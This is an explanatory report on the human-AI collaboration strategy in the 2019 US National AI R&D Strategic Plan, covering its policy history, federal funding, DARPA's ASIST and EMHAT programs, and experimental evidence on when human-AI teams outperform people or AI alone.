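# Human-AI collaboration in the 2019 US National AI R&D Strategic Plan

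## What the 2019 plan asked for and what research followed

The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan sets out the US government's priorities for the AI research that federal agencies fund. The first version appeared in 2016, under President Obama, and the White House issued updates in 2019 and 2023. The 2019 update has eight strategies. Strategy 2, "Develop Effective Methods for Human-AI Collaboration", covers people and AI systems dividing the work toward a shared goal, as when a doctor and a diagnostic program examine the same patient. The US military usually calls this human-machine teaming. Research on it draws on AI and on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Much of this research concerns how to split a task between a person and an AI system, and how the person can tell when to rely on the system and when to overrule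 it.

### Authorship and force

The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). The committee is a group of agency heads within the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across the executive branch. According to the 2016 plan of the same title, the administration announced a new Council subcommittee on machine learning on May 3, 2016. By June 15, the subcommittee had directed NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on computing and networking, to write that plan.

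In August 2018, the Trump administration told the Select Committee to update the 2016 plan. A public request for comments the next month drew nearly 50 responses, none of which asked the committee to drop any of the plan's strategies. On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which launched the American AI Initiative. The committee published its update that June to support the initiative.

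Any legal force comes from the order, which told the heads of agencies that perform or fund AI research to treat it as a research priority in their budgets, "as appropriate to their respective agencies' missions". Michael Kratsios, then the President's deputy assistant for technology policy, wrote in the plan's cover letter that it "does not define specific research agendas for Federal agency investments". Instead, the plan sets expectations for the federal portfolio as a whole. It deliberately avoids regulation and rules on how anyone deploys AI, and it leaves detailed roadmaps to others. Strategy 2 has no budget or deadline. An agency could therefore spend nothing on human-AI collaboration and still be in line with the plan, provided that other agencies funded that work.

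### The text of Strategy 2

Most of Strategy 2 dates from 2016. The committee kept the original wording of the first seven strategies and put its additions in shaded boxes at the top of each. It warned that some of the older details might be out of date.

According to the older text, fully autonomous systems are useful in some settings, such as under water or in deep space, but in many other fields, such as disaster recovery and medical diagnosis, people and AI do best together because their strengths are complementary. Most existing combinations are "point solutions", each tied to one environment, one platform and one goal. Nobody can build a separate solution for every possible use, so researchers need general methods. The committee acknowledged that a system made for one problem may work better on that problem, while a general system takes less human effort to build and moves more easily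 between uses. It asked researchers to explore this tradeoff and left the answer open.

The weak step in the committee's argument is the claim that humans and AI do better together, which it stated as fact without citing an experiment. Their different strengths do not guarantee this, since somebody still has to know whose judgment to follow in a given case. Experimenters have since measured the performance of such combinations directly, and the results depend heavily on the task.

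The committee then described three ways to divide work between people and AI. AI can work alongside a person, handling peripheral tasks that support the person's decisions, such as holding items in working memory, retrieving information from longer-term memory, or making predictions. When the person is overloaded, AI can take on complex monitoring, decision making or diagnosis. The committee's examples are automated medical diagnosis and the ground proximity warning systems that alert pilots when an aircraft is too close to the terrain. AI can also work in place of a person on tasks for which people have very limited abilities: doing complex mathematics, guiding moving systems in contested environments, handling some of the control of machinery in toxic surroundings, and responding very fast, as in the control room of a nuclear reactor.

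This scheme sorts tasks by whether the human is coping, overloaded, or not up to the job. It does not specify who has the final decision. A ground proximity warning and an automated diagnosis are both examples of help for an overloaded person, but the warning leaves the pilot flying the aircraft, while the diagnosis may or may not leave the final decision to the doctor. For tasks where AI replaces people, the committee included no test of the AI's reliability before it takes over, even though there may be no reliable machine for a task that people do slowly or poorly.

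To get the interaction right, the committee wrote, designers must avoid excessive complexity and two opposite errors of judgment: overtrust, which means accepting AI output that is wrong, and undertrust, which means rejecting output that is right. It offered four design principles, citing a 1999 textbook on engineering psychology by Wickens and Hollands:

- Interfaces, controls and displays should be intuitive.
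- Operators should stay informed, with critical information, the state of the AI system and any change in that state on display.
- Operators should stay trained, through recurrent practice that covers the algorithms and logic of the system and the ways in which it can be expected to fail.
- Automation should be flexible, so that operators can decide whether to use it, and adaptive, so that it can support them when they are tired or have too much to do.

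These rules are sensible, but they come from an era of cockpits and control rooms and fit some of the plan's own cases badly. An operator cannot meaningfully choose whether to use a system designed to react faster than people can. The training principle also assumes that someone knows which failures to expect. Engineers can often list these for conventional automation, but the list may be incomplete for a system that learned its behavior from data.

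The committee asked for four lines of research. The first was human-aware AI, meaning AI that represents the goals, knowledge and state of the people it works with and acts on that representation. The committee wanted these systems to model what a user intends, interrupt only when necessary, observe social norms and respond to emotions. The second was augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the same person without it. This included tools ranging from smart glasses to brain implants, and wider use of active learning, in which an algorithm consults an expert only about the cases it is unsure of. The third was visualization and interfaces. The committee wanted displays that convey the right information fast enough for safety-critical work, and designs that allow for communication delays, such as those with a Mars rover, which has to operate largely on its own because signals take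 many minutes to arrive. The fourth was language processing that would let people communicate with AI systems as effectively as they do with one another. The plan gives no measure of success for any of the four, so it is hard to say what completing Strategy 2 would have looked like.

The 2019 plan's shaded box mostly gives context. Its heading adds an "increasing focus on the future of work", and its text describes the field's growth since 2016. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had made human-AI collaboration the emerging topic of its 2018 conference, and the largest conference on human-computer interaction had held a workshop in May 2019 on bridging that field and AI. The committee also put new emphasis on the 2016 principle that appropriate trust in AI requires explainability, and tied it to collaboration. Finally, it urged agencies to support AI that can work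 with its users in both anticipated and unanticipated circumstances.

A sidebar describes recent agency programs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had a program, Future of Work at the Human-Technology Frontier, on intelligent technologies that work with people across a range of workplaces. The weather agency NOAA was pairing forecasters with AI for severe storms, an arrangement the committee called "humans above the loop" because forecasters oversee the predictions and direct the outcome. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had research on language processing that used 96.3 million facts extracted from the citations in MEDLINE, a medical database. The Department of Energy's entry was a workshop report on machine learning in science, which included a forecast that human-AI collaboration would transform how scientists work.

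The sidebar "Recent agency R&D programs" offers less than its heading suggests, since only the NSF and NOAA entries describe programs squarely about people and AI working together. The Department of Energy entry is a report rather than a program. The NIH entry is about extracting facts from text, which may well help a person who later uses them but doesn't itself divide work between people and AI.

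### Did the plan motivate research?

All four sidebar entries were under way when the update came out in June 2019, so the update cannot have caused them. The committee introduced them as efforts that agencies had begun since the 2016 plan was released. That plan might have influenced them, but the timing alone is not enough to establish this. NSF's Future of Work program is the clearest example of research that closely fits Strategy 2 but did not result from the 2019 update.

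Much the same holds for the federal progress report on AI research for 2016–2019, which covers 23 agencies. It is a useful inventory of what agencies were doing, but it is weak evidence of the 2019 update's influence because it covers only a few months after the update. When an agency lists existing work under a new heading, it shows how the work relates to federal priorities but does not show that those priorities led the agency to start it.

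Later programs are better candidates, above all the National AI Research Institutes, a network of centers led by NSF. But Congress authorized the institutes in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2021, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), and an act of Congress is a much stronger reason to fund something than a plan that sets no agency's agenda. Later expansions have a more recent cause. In July 2025, a week after the White House published a new AI policy, the American Institute of Physics reported that NSF would soon announce new funding for the institutes, and presented this as a response to the policy (AIP, 2025). A year later, GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* listed NSF's plans for additional institutes among the programs that had followed from the policy. The 2019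 plan may have helped prepare for some of this work, but it was not the immediate cause of the 2025 round.

The influence of such plans does show in how agencies justify their budgets. In the AI chapter of its fiscal year 2026 budget request, NSF cites the White House's call for comments on the next strategic plan to support spending on research infrastructure. The same chapter has a goal for the AI research workforce that includes people "working on or alongside AI systems", which is very close to the heading the Select Committee gave its workforce strategy in 2019. Program officers appear to borrow the plans' language when they explain what they want to fund. This influence is modest, but it may be the most one could hope for from a document that only sets expectations.

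Federal spending is another check on what research followed the plan, but human-AI collaboration has no budget line of its own. The National Science and Technology Council reports federal computing research in twelve categories and includes human-AI collaboration in the one for AI. A related category covers human interaction with computers more broadly, including assistive devices, exoskeletons and virtual reality, and only partly overlaps with Strategy 2. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

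| Category | FY2024, actual | FY2025, estimate | FY2026, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interaction, communication and augmentation | 700.3 | 715.4 | 367.0 |
| NSF's part of it | 98.3 | 78.4 | 30.5 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| NSF's part of it | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
| All twelve categories | 11,218.1 | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 |

The President's May 2025 request for 2026 would cut the human interaction category by 49 percent from the 2025 estimate, compared with 22 percent for AI and 33 percent overall. The cuts do not appear to single out research on people and machines. About half of the reduction in human interaction falls on NIH, whose computing research the White House wanted to reduce across the board. At NSF, the category would lose 61 percent, close to the 57 percent cut to the agency's total for all twelve categories. AI is the exception, with a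 cut at NSF of 25 percent. Human-AI collaboration depends on both AI and human-computer interaction, but work on it is thus safer if a program officer can classify it as AI. The Council cautions that what agencies finally spend may differ from these proposals.

### The plan's standing since 2019

The Biden White House kept Strategy 2 in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), which judged the 2019 strategies broadly valid and added a ninth, on international cooperation. Two years later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, told the government in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) that the plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration". That may be fair for the plan as a whole, but the history of Strategy 2 suggests more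 continuity. The first Trump administration reprinted the Obama administration's text on collaboration almost unchanged, and the Biden administration then kept the strategy.

The second Trump administration set out to break with that pattern. According to the notice that opens NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, it asked the public from April 29 to May 29, 2025 how the 2023 plan "can be rewritten" to make the United States the unrivaled leader in AI, and the new version was to cover the next three to five years. In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which prompted NSF's announcement about its institutes, recommended publishing a new strategic plan.

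More than a year later, on August 20, 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy still owed the plan, and the office does not appear to have published it since. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the policy's 103 recommendations as of August 27, found seven completed and 54 partly carried out, with the strongest record where an agency could satisfy a recommendation simply by issuing a document. The delay is a little surprising because a strategic plan is that kind of task.

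Until it appears, two official texts from 2026 best indicate where collaboration stands, and they differ in emphasis. In the budget supplement of May 2026, the National Science and Technology Council still lists human-AI collaboration as a focus of federal AI research. The stated purposes have shifted to raising US productivity, empowering American workers and protecting free speech, and the Council wants systems that improve human decision making in "warfighting, homeland security, and critical infrastructure". The 2019 plan gave more detail on what a person needs from a machine to work with it.

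The other text is the annual memorandum on research priorities, dated July 21, 2026, which guides agencies' budgets for fiscal year 2028. Kratsios and Vought (2026), in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, mention neither human-AI collaboration nor a new strategic plan. Kratsios, who signed the 2019 plan's cover letter, now directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Russell Vought directs the White House budget office. They ask agencies to fund AI as an instrument of discovery, "not merely as a tool to augment existing capabilities". That passage is about scientific research, not augmentation in hospitals or weather offices. Within science, the change since 2019 is clear. The Select Committee then reported the Energy Department's expectation that people and AI working together would transform research, while Kratsios and Vought now want investment in automated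 laboratories where AI systems generate the hypotheses, conduct the experiments and interpret the results.

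## AI that understands the people it works with

The first line of research in Strategy 2 is human-aware AI. The Select Committee described three levels at which such AI could take account of the people it works with.

At the shallowest level of understanding, a system reacts when a user rejects a suggestion. A navigation app, for example, drops the rejected route and offers the next best one. A deeper system models the user's past actions, so the app learns that this driver avoids highways. The deepest kind models the user's intentions, using an accurate account of how people think. The app might infer from the time of day and an unexpected turn that the driver is picking up a child on the way home, and stop trying to correct the detour.

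A system can be easy to use without understanding its users. A good ticket machine has large buttons and clear instructions, but it treats every passenger alike. One way to tell ease of use from human awareness is to imagine changing only what the user knows or wants. Suppose two rescuers stand at the same door and only one knows that the room behind it is dangerous. A display that is merely easy to use gives both the same clear warning, while a human-aware one warns only the rescuer who doesn't know. By this test, the shallowest depth of understanding barely counts, since an app can cross a route off its list without learning anything about the driver.

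### When to interrupt

The committee wanted a system to interrupt people only "when necessary and appropriate". Decision theory offers a simple way to make that precise. The system should speak up when

*probability that the person needs the message × benefit if they do > cost of interrupting*

Suppose an advisor estimates a 30 percent chance that a rescuer has overlooked a shortcut that would save 60 seconds. Reading the message takes 10 seconds whether or not the rescuer needed it. The expected saving is 0.3 × 60 = 18 seconds, so the advisor should send the message, for an average net gain of 8 seconds. It should not send it if the chance is below about 17 percent, or if the rescuer is doing something so delicate that an interruption would cause a 20-second delay.

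The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. The probability depends on what the person already knows, and the disruption depends on what they are doing at that moment, so the system needs a model of the person before it can apply the rule. The rule also treats each message separately, though ten messages that are each worth sending may together lead people to ignore the eleventh. Finally, it compares speaking now with never speaking, when the best choice may be to wait half a minute for a pause.

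### The ASIST program

The most ambitious attempt to build advisors of this kind was Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. ASIST fits Strategy 2 closely but did not result from the update, since DARPA (2019) announced it in March 2019, three months before the updated plan came out.

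Its goal was to give machines a theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict their actions. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes a story about two dolls that psychologists often use to test for this ability in children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally's belief differs from the facts. In DARPA's *ASIST*, which applies the idea to teams, an AI teammate should infer its partners' goals and what they know about the situation, predict what they will need, and offer help that suits the circumstances.

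The researchers built their test in Minecraft, a video game that is easy to customize, and began with AI that only watched the players. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, a DARPA briefing (Elliott and Sandberg, 2021), reports that each player in the first study received one of three kinds of training, and the AI had to work out which from the player's behavior. It was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In the second study, which involved 68 teams of three, the AI predicted players' actions, such as which victim they would treat, with accuracy ranging from 74.7 to 99.2 percent.

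*Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* reports that the AI also beat human observers at both kinds of inference. The comparison was not quite even, because the people watched video while the AI received a time-stamped log of events. The scores also may not measure theory of mind, since a program can learn which patterns of movement go with which kinds of training without representing anyone's beliefs. Elliott and Sandberg nevertheless considered the training task about as close as one could get to testing true theory of mind.

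In the third study, the AI had to give advice. Three players searched a partly collapsed building for victims. The medic diagnosed injuries, the engineer could see which structures were about to give way, and the fast-moving searcher carried a heartbeat sensor. Players could stabilize a critically injured victim only when two of them were close by. They could also place markers that appeared on a shared map. Each team played two missions of up to 17 minutes. Research groups at universities and companies supplied six AI advisors, which sent the players written messages.

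The advisor from the University of Southern California (USC) shows how such a system could work. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* that it relied on measures from other programs rather than observing the building or the players directly. These measures included the players' anxiety, their trust in one another and the number of requests teammates had left unanswered. The advisor used them to update its estimates of how well the team was coordinating, staying motivated and monitoring its situation, then chose the message it predicted would improve these most. The researchers set the strengths of the links in this model by hand, with what they called "significant guesswork".

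### Did the advice help?

In *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) examined 232 missions in which the advisors sent 2,067 messages, about nine per mission. They sorted the messages by type and checked, for each advisor, whether teams that received a larger share of one type did better in their final mission.

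| Type of message | Advisor | Outcome | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Charles River Analytics | Mission score | 0.54 | 0.049 |
| Mission status update | USC | Mission score | 0.57 | 0.040 |
| Strategy for a player's role | SIFT | Mission score | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| Motivation | Charles River Analytics | Mission score | −0.56 | 0.037 |
| Motivation | USC | Critical victims rescued | −0.61 | 0.028 |

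A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and −1 means that one falls perfectly as the other rises. Facts and role-specific advice were therefore associated with better results, and encouragement with worse. The most common motivational message told players to keep going and do their best teamwork, which had little to do with any particular team's situation. Bendell and colleagues suspect that it distracted or annoyed people.

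This may be true, but the evidence is weak. Each advisor worked with only about 14 teams, so one or two unusual teams could shift a correlation a lot. Bendell and colleagues' analysis was exploratory, and they accepted any result with a p-value below 0.05 without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if none of the message types had any effect, a hundred such comparisons would produce about five false positives. They acknowledge this increased risk.

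Cause and effect could also run the other way, since an advisor may encourage a team because it is losing. Teams placed fewer markers when reminders about markers made up a larger share of the USC advisor's messages. Bendell and colleagues say the reminders reduced marker use, but it seems at least as likely that the advisor was reminding teams that had neglected their markers. Because the analysis measured each type of message as a share of the total, more encouragement also meant proportionally less information, and the figures can't show which mattered. A companion paper, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, also links motivational messages to worse performance, but it comes from the same program, so it isn't independent confirmation.

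ASIST also included teams with a human advisor and teams with none, which would make for a more informative comparison. Pynadath and colleagues report that teams with a human advisor did not do significantly better than teams without an advisor. Teams with the researchers' own AI advisor had the worst mission scores of all, but the best score for collective effort. Some of its messages seem to have worked as intended. After the advisor pointed out that a player was ignoring teammates' requests, such lapses became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. A general reminder to help a teammate with outstanding requests was followed by improvement in only 2 of 20.

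The USC teams may have been weaker to begin with. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, reanalyzed transcripts from 111 teams across all eight conditions. They grouped missions by the words players used and ranked the groups by average score. Among teams without an advisor, 16 of 28 missions fell into the three best groups and 5 into the three worst. Among teams with the USC advisor, 9 missions fell into the three best groups and 13 into the three worst. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the teams without an advisor looked better because stronger teams had ended up in that condition.

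Their method can't show whether the teams were weak to begin with, however, because the transcripts come from the missions, when the advisors were already at work. The same analysis found that every AI advisor changed how teams talked, so a team that looks weak may have been disrupted by its advisor. Pynadath and colleagues have better evidence that the groups were uneven. The players paired with their advisor had generally scored lower on tests of gaming skill before the missions began. With so few teams and such a difference at the start, the experiment doesn't show whether AI advice raised or lowered scores. Adam Fouse of Aptima, which ran the evaluation with Arizona State University, said in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) that the AI's ability to give the right information at the right time was "a bit limited".

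### Was theory of mind needed?

Gurney, who had worked on the USC advisor, raises the more basic objection that players could excel at the ASIST tasks without much social interaction. This made the advisors' theory of mind largely redundant, even if their advice was sometimes valuable. The game's design gives this some support. Only the engineer could see certain hazards, but a marker on the shared map showed them to everyone. An advisor could therefore help by reminding players to use the map, without inferring what anybody believed.

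If Gurney is right, the poor results are weak evidence about the value of theory of mind, because the experiment gave it too little opportunity to help. A fairer test needs a task in which people fail because they misjudge one another's intentions. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) come close to this with a randomized trial of an AI coach.

Each participant worked on a web page with one teammate, a computer-controlled robot. In one task, the pair had to carry three boxes to a truck, lifting each box together. In the other, they drove a police car and a fire truck to rescue seven flood victims, sometimes together and sometimes apart. The partners saw only part of the scene and could not talk, so either could easily head for the wrong place.

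To train the coach, the researchers had 40 other people play the same games and report where they meant to go next. The coach used this data to learn to estimate a player's current intention from their moves. During a game, it predicted two scores, one if the partners carried on as they were and one if they agreed on the best plan. It interrupted only when the difference exceeded a set penalty for interrupting plus a safety margin. In the box task the penalty was one time step and the margin was five, so the coach stayed silent unless it expected to save more than six steps. In the flood task, where simulated lives were at stake, the researchers set the penalty to zero.

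The trial had 30 participants with the coach and 30 without. In the box task, the average score after subtracting the penalty for interruptions was 90.8 with the coach and 78.6 without it. In the flood task, coached participants rescued an average of 6.1 victims, against 5.3 for the others. Both differences were statistically significant. The coach interrupted an average of 3.9 times in the box task and 2.3 times in the flood task.

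This is much stronger evidence than the ASIST correlations because participants were randomly assigned to receive coaching or not. It shows that well-timed advice from a system that models intentions can improve performance, but not that modeling intentions caused the improvement. The coach could see the whole scene while the participants could not, and the control group had no coach at all. A third group, with a coach that saw everything but recommended the best plan at fixed intervals, would have separated the effect of understanding people from the effect of seeing more. Each team was also only one person and a robot whose behavior the researchers had programmed.

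ASIST moved on to a harder task in which teams of three disposed of bombs, and collected data from 1,160 games. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) reports that a team's performance in these games did not significantly affect how its members rated their AI advisor. DARPA had originally wanted more than 95 percent of users to report trusting the AI by the program's last phase, a target an advisor could presumably reach without helping anyone.

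### Simulated teammates

Much of the trouble with ASIST was a shortage of participants. Team experiments need several people at the same time, and Nancy Cooke, who led Arizona State's part of the program, told ASU News that such experiments typically have too few participants for firm statistical conclusions. DARPA's later program, EMHAT, largely replaces human participants with simulated ones. DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* describes these "digital twins", which researchers create with generative AI and pair with AI systems on tasks resembling military ones. The researchers measure how often the team completes its task and whether the AI adapts to its simulated partner's behavior.

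This makes it practical to run thousands of missions with many kinds of teammate, including under conditions hard to arrange with volunteers. The hard question is then whether the simulated person behaves like a real one, rather than how the AI advisor behaves. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, 2024) addresses part of this question by comparing how well different language models reproduce the way people's trust in an AI teammate develops. The recordings from ASIST offer a further check. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), simulated players carried out the rescue task and completed a survey like the one the human players had filled in.

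Such checks are essential because an AI advisor and a simulated person built on similar language models may reproduce the same errors about how people behave, and the advisor would then appear to understand its partner very well. Simulation is best suited to finding designs that fail and choosing which of the others to try on people. The final test of a human-aware system still needs human participants.

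### The language goals

A system that can talk with people can learn more directly what they want. In 2019 the committee judged that computers could recognize fluent English in real time in quiet surroundings, and it listed what they could not yet do. Progress since then has been large but uneven.

The goal of recognizing noisy and accented speech has been partly met. Speech recognition now works well enough for daily use with ordinary background noise and widely spoken accents. Errors still rise when several people talk at once or when a speaker's accent was rare in the training recordings.

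**Children's speech: partly met.** Young children pronounce words less consistently than adults, and developers have far fewer recordings of them to train on.

**The goal of recognizing impaired speech has been partly met.** In a 2025 competition organized by the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, the best system got about 8 percent of words wrong on recordings of people with speech disabilities. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the average may include people whose speech the system hardly recognizes.

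Sign language translation is still an open problem. In May 2025, Google announced SignGemma, a model for translating sign language into text, and said it worked best from American Sign Language into English. There are many other sign languages, each with its own grammar, and a conversation also requires translation into sign language.

**The goal of real-time dialogue has been met for one person but remains open for teams.** Voice assistants can now hold a fluent spoken conversation and stop when the user interrupts. A group working under pressure is harder to follow. In the bomb-disposal study, the ASIST researchers restricted players to text chat and preset signals, so the AI did not have to process live speech. Players answered their advisor by choosing from a list of replies.

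Current AI partly meets the plan's aim of inferring people's goals and intentions. Assistants usually grasp what a user wants from an incomplete request, but understanding a team from its conversation is harder. When Jalal-Kamali and colleagues asked Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, to label their groups of missions by behavior, it called the worst-performing group "Good Communication". The researchers note that newer models may well do better.

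**The goal of repairing misunderstandings has been partly met.** Assistants readily accept a correction, but they don't always notice that they need one. In the 2025 paper *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues reported that the models they tested scored 39 percent lower on average when instructions arrived over several messages instead of all at once. The models tended to guess at missing details early and then stick with the guess. The users were simulated and the models have since been replaced, so the figure doesn't measure how today's systems perform.

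**The goal of generalizing across languages has been partly met.** In November 2025, Meta released a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. It got fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of those languages. Transcribing a language is only a first step toward conversing in it, and even the transcripts remain unreliable for hundreds of these languages.

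## When a person with AI does better than either alone

The trial of the *Socratic* coach compared people with and without an AI advisor. This comparison tests only for augmentation, an improvement on the person working alone. Synergy is harder because the person and the AI together must also beat the AI alone. A novice chess player who consults a strong program will win far more games than before, but if the novice sometimes ignores its best moves, the program would have won even more by itself.

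The goal of Strategy 2 is augmentation, meaning that a person does better with AI than without it. But the National Science and Technology Council's premise that people and AI often do best together implies synergy, meaning that the combination also does better than the AI alone. Augmentation is still a reasonable aim where law or safety requires a person to decide, because the AI can't be used alone there. Elsewhere, an organization that checks only for augmentation may be employing someone whose involvement makes the results worse than the AI's would be alone.

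### The accuracy condition

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether or not a scan shows a tumor. The AI gives its answer, and the person sees it and makes the final choice. Three numbers determine how often that choice is right:

- *a*, the AI's accuracy
- *r*, the share of right advice that the person accepts
- *f*, the share of wrong advice that the person overrides

Undertrust lowers *r*, and overtrust lowers *f*. The AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person accepts a share *r* of those, which contributes *ar* right answers. In the remaining 1 − *a* of cases the AI is wrong. With only two options, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, which contributes (1 − *a*)*f*. So

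*team accuracy = ar + (1 − a)f*

The AI alone scores *a*. The team therefore beats it only if

*(1 − a)f > a(1 − r)*

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which the person changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and a doctor who would score 80 percent alone accepts 95 percent of its right advice and corrects 30 percent of its wrong advice. In every 100 cases, the doctor corrects three of the AI's errors and introduces 4.5 new ones. Team accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone.

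Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) shows how selective the person has to be. If the AI is 90 percent accurate, the person must be more than nine times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. If it is 98 percent accurate, the person must be more than 49 times as likely. If the doctor still accepts 95 percent of the more accurate AI's right advice and catches all of its errors, the team's accuracy is only 0.951, below the AI's own 0.98.

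So a person whose habits stay the same can go from improving an AI's results to making them worse, because the AI got better. Augmentation may grow over the same period, which makes the change easy to miss.

The habits can change. People may learn to intervene less often, though a better AI's remaining errors may also be harder to spot. The person may also know something that the AI doesn't. A doctor who has just heard that a patient stopped taking a drug can override the AI's advice where that matters and accept the rest. The formula also weights all errors equally, while a missed tumor usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan.

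When a question has more than two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong one must still find the right one. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected a wrong AI suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9 percent of the time. Writing a report or a program is different because a person can keep the good parts of a draft and fix the rest.

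The person and the AI also need to make different mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) show in a mathematical model that if their errors overlap too much, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. They add that outperforming the better one gets harder as both become more accurate. However, their approximate formula for the permitted overlap implies the opposite, and they derive it for accuracies near chance, so it's unreliable for strong systems. Their result doesn't cover conversations in which the person and the AI reach an answer that neither had at the start.

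### What experiments have found

The standard evidence on synergy predates the spread of generative AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

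People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. In tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse by 0.27. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. That gain was not statistically significant, since it came from only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

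It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
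| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To raise accuracy on the birds from the AI's 73 percent to 90 percent, participants must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. That seems plausible, and it would make collaboration less promising on any task where AI outperforms the people who check it.

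In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), cover 420 papers, all on experiments with generative AI. They find much the same result as before, even though generative AI is best known for creating things. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20, which is still significant.

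AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong. A larger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91 percent can show augmentation but not whether adding a person improved on the AI alone.

The 2026 analysis supports one idea from 2024. Combinations did better, on both augmentation and synergy, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the earlier set had assigned the parts in advance, and in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

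Human-AI teams fall short on average, but some in 2026 did better than either a person or AI alone. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams got 81.7 percent of answers right, compared with slightly more than a third for people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team. The people were far less accurate than the AI, so a person doesn't have to be better than the AI at a task for the team to outperform both. However, these people could compare answers from two AI systems, and only 7.7 percent of their final answers differed from both.

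*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes another success, in reviewing cases where a court may rule against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with AI generally did better than unassisted reviewers or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly, but the gains from correct recommendations outweighed those losses.

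### Explanations and displays

The plan proposed to address misplaced trust through clearer displays and explainable AI. To produce synergy reliably, a display should raise both *r* and *f*. A display that only makes the AI more convincing will raise *r* and lower *f*. Team accuracy may then rise if the AI is good, but the person contributes less.

When the 2019 update came out, DARPA was already testing AI explanations in a four-year program called Explainable AI. Turek's 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports on user studies with 12,700 participants in total. Participants preferred AI that explained its decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting one could make performance worse.

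Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is what a higher *f* requires. But the briefing gives no figures for this, and one of its examples is a reason for caution. Radiologists who saw examples explaining how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. They had learned about the AI, but not necessarily how to tell when it is wrong.

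Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the program, concluded that explanations need to be highly tailored to their scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Strategy 2's goal of developing general methods rather than solutions built for one use.

Later experiments have found that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI gave wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. The estimated drop is imprecise, ranging from 1 to 25 percent.

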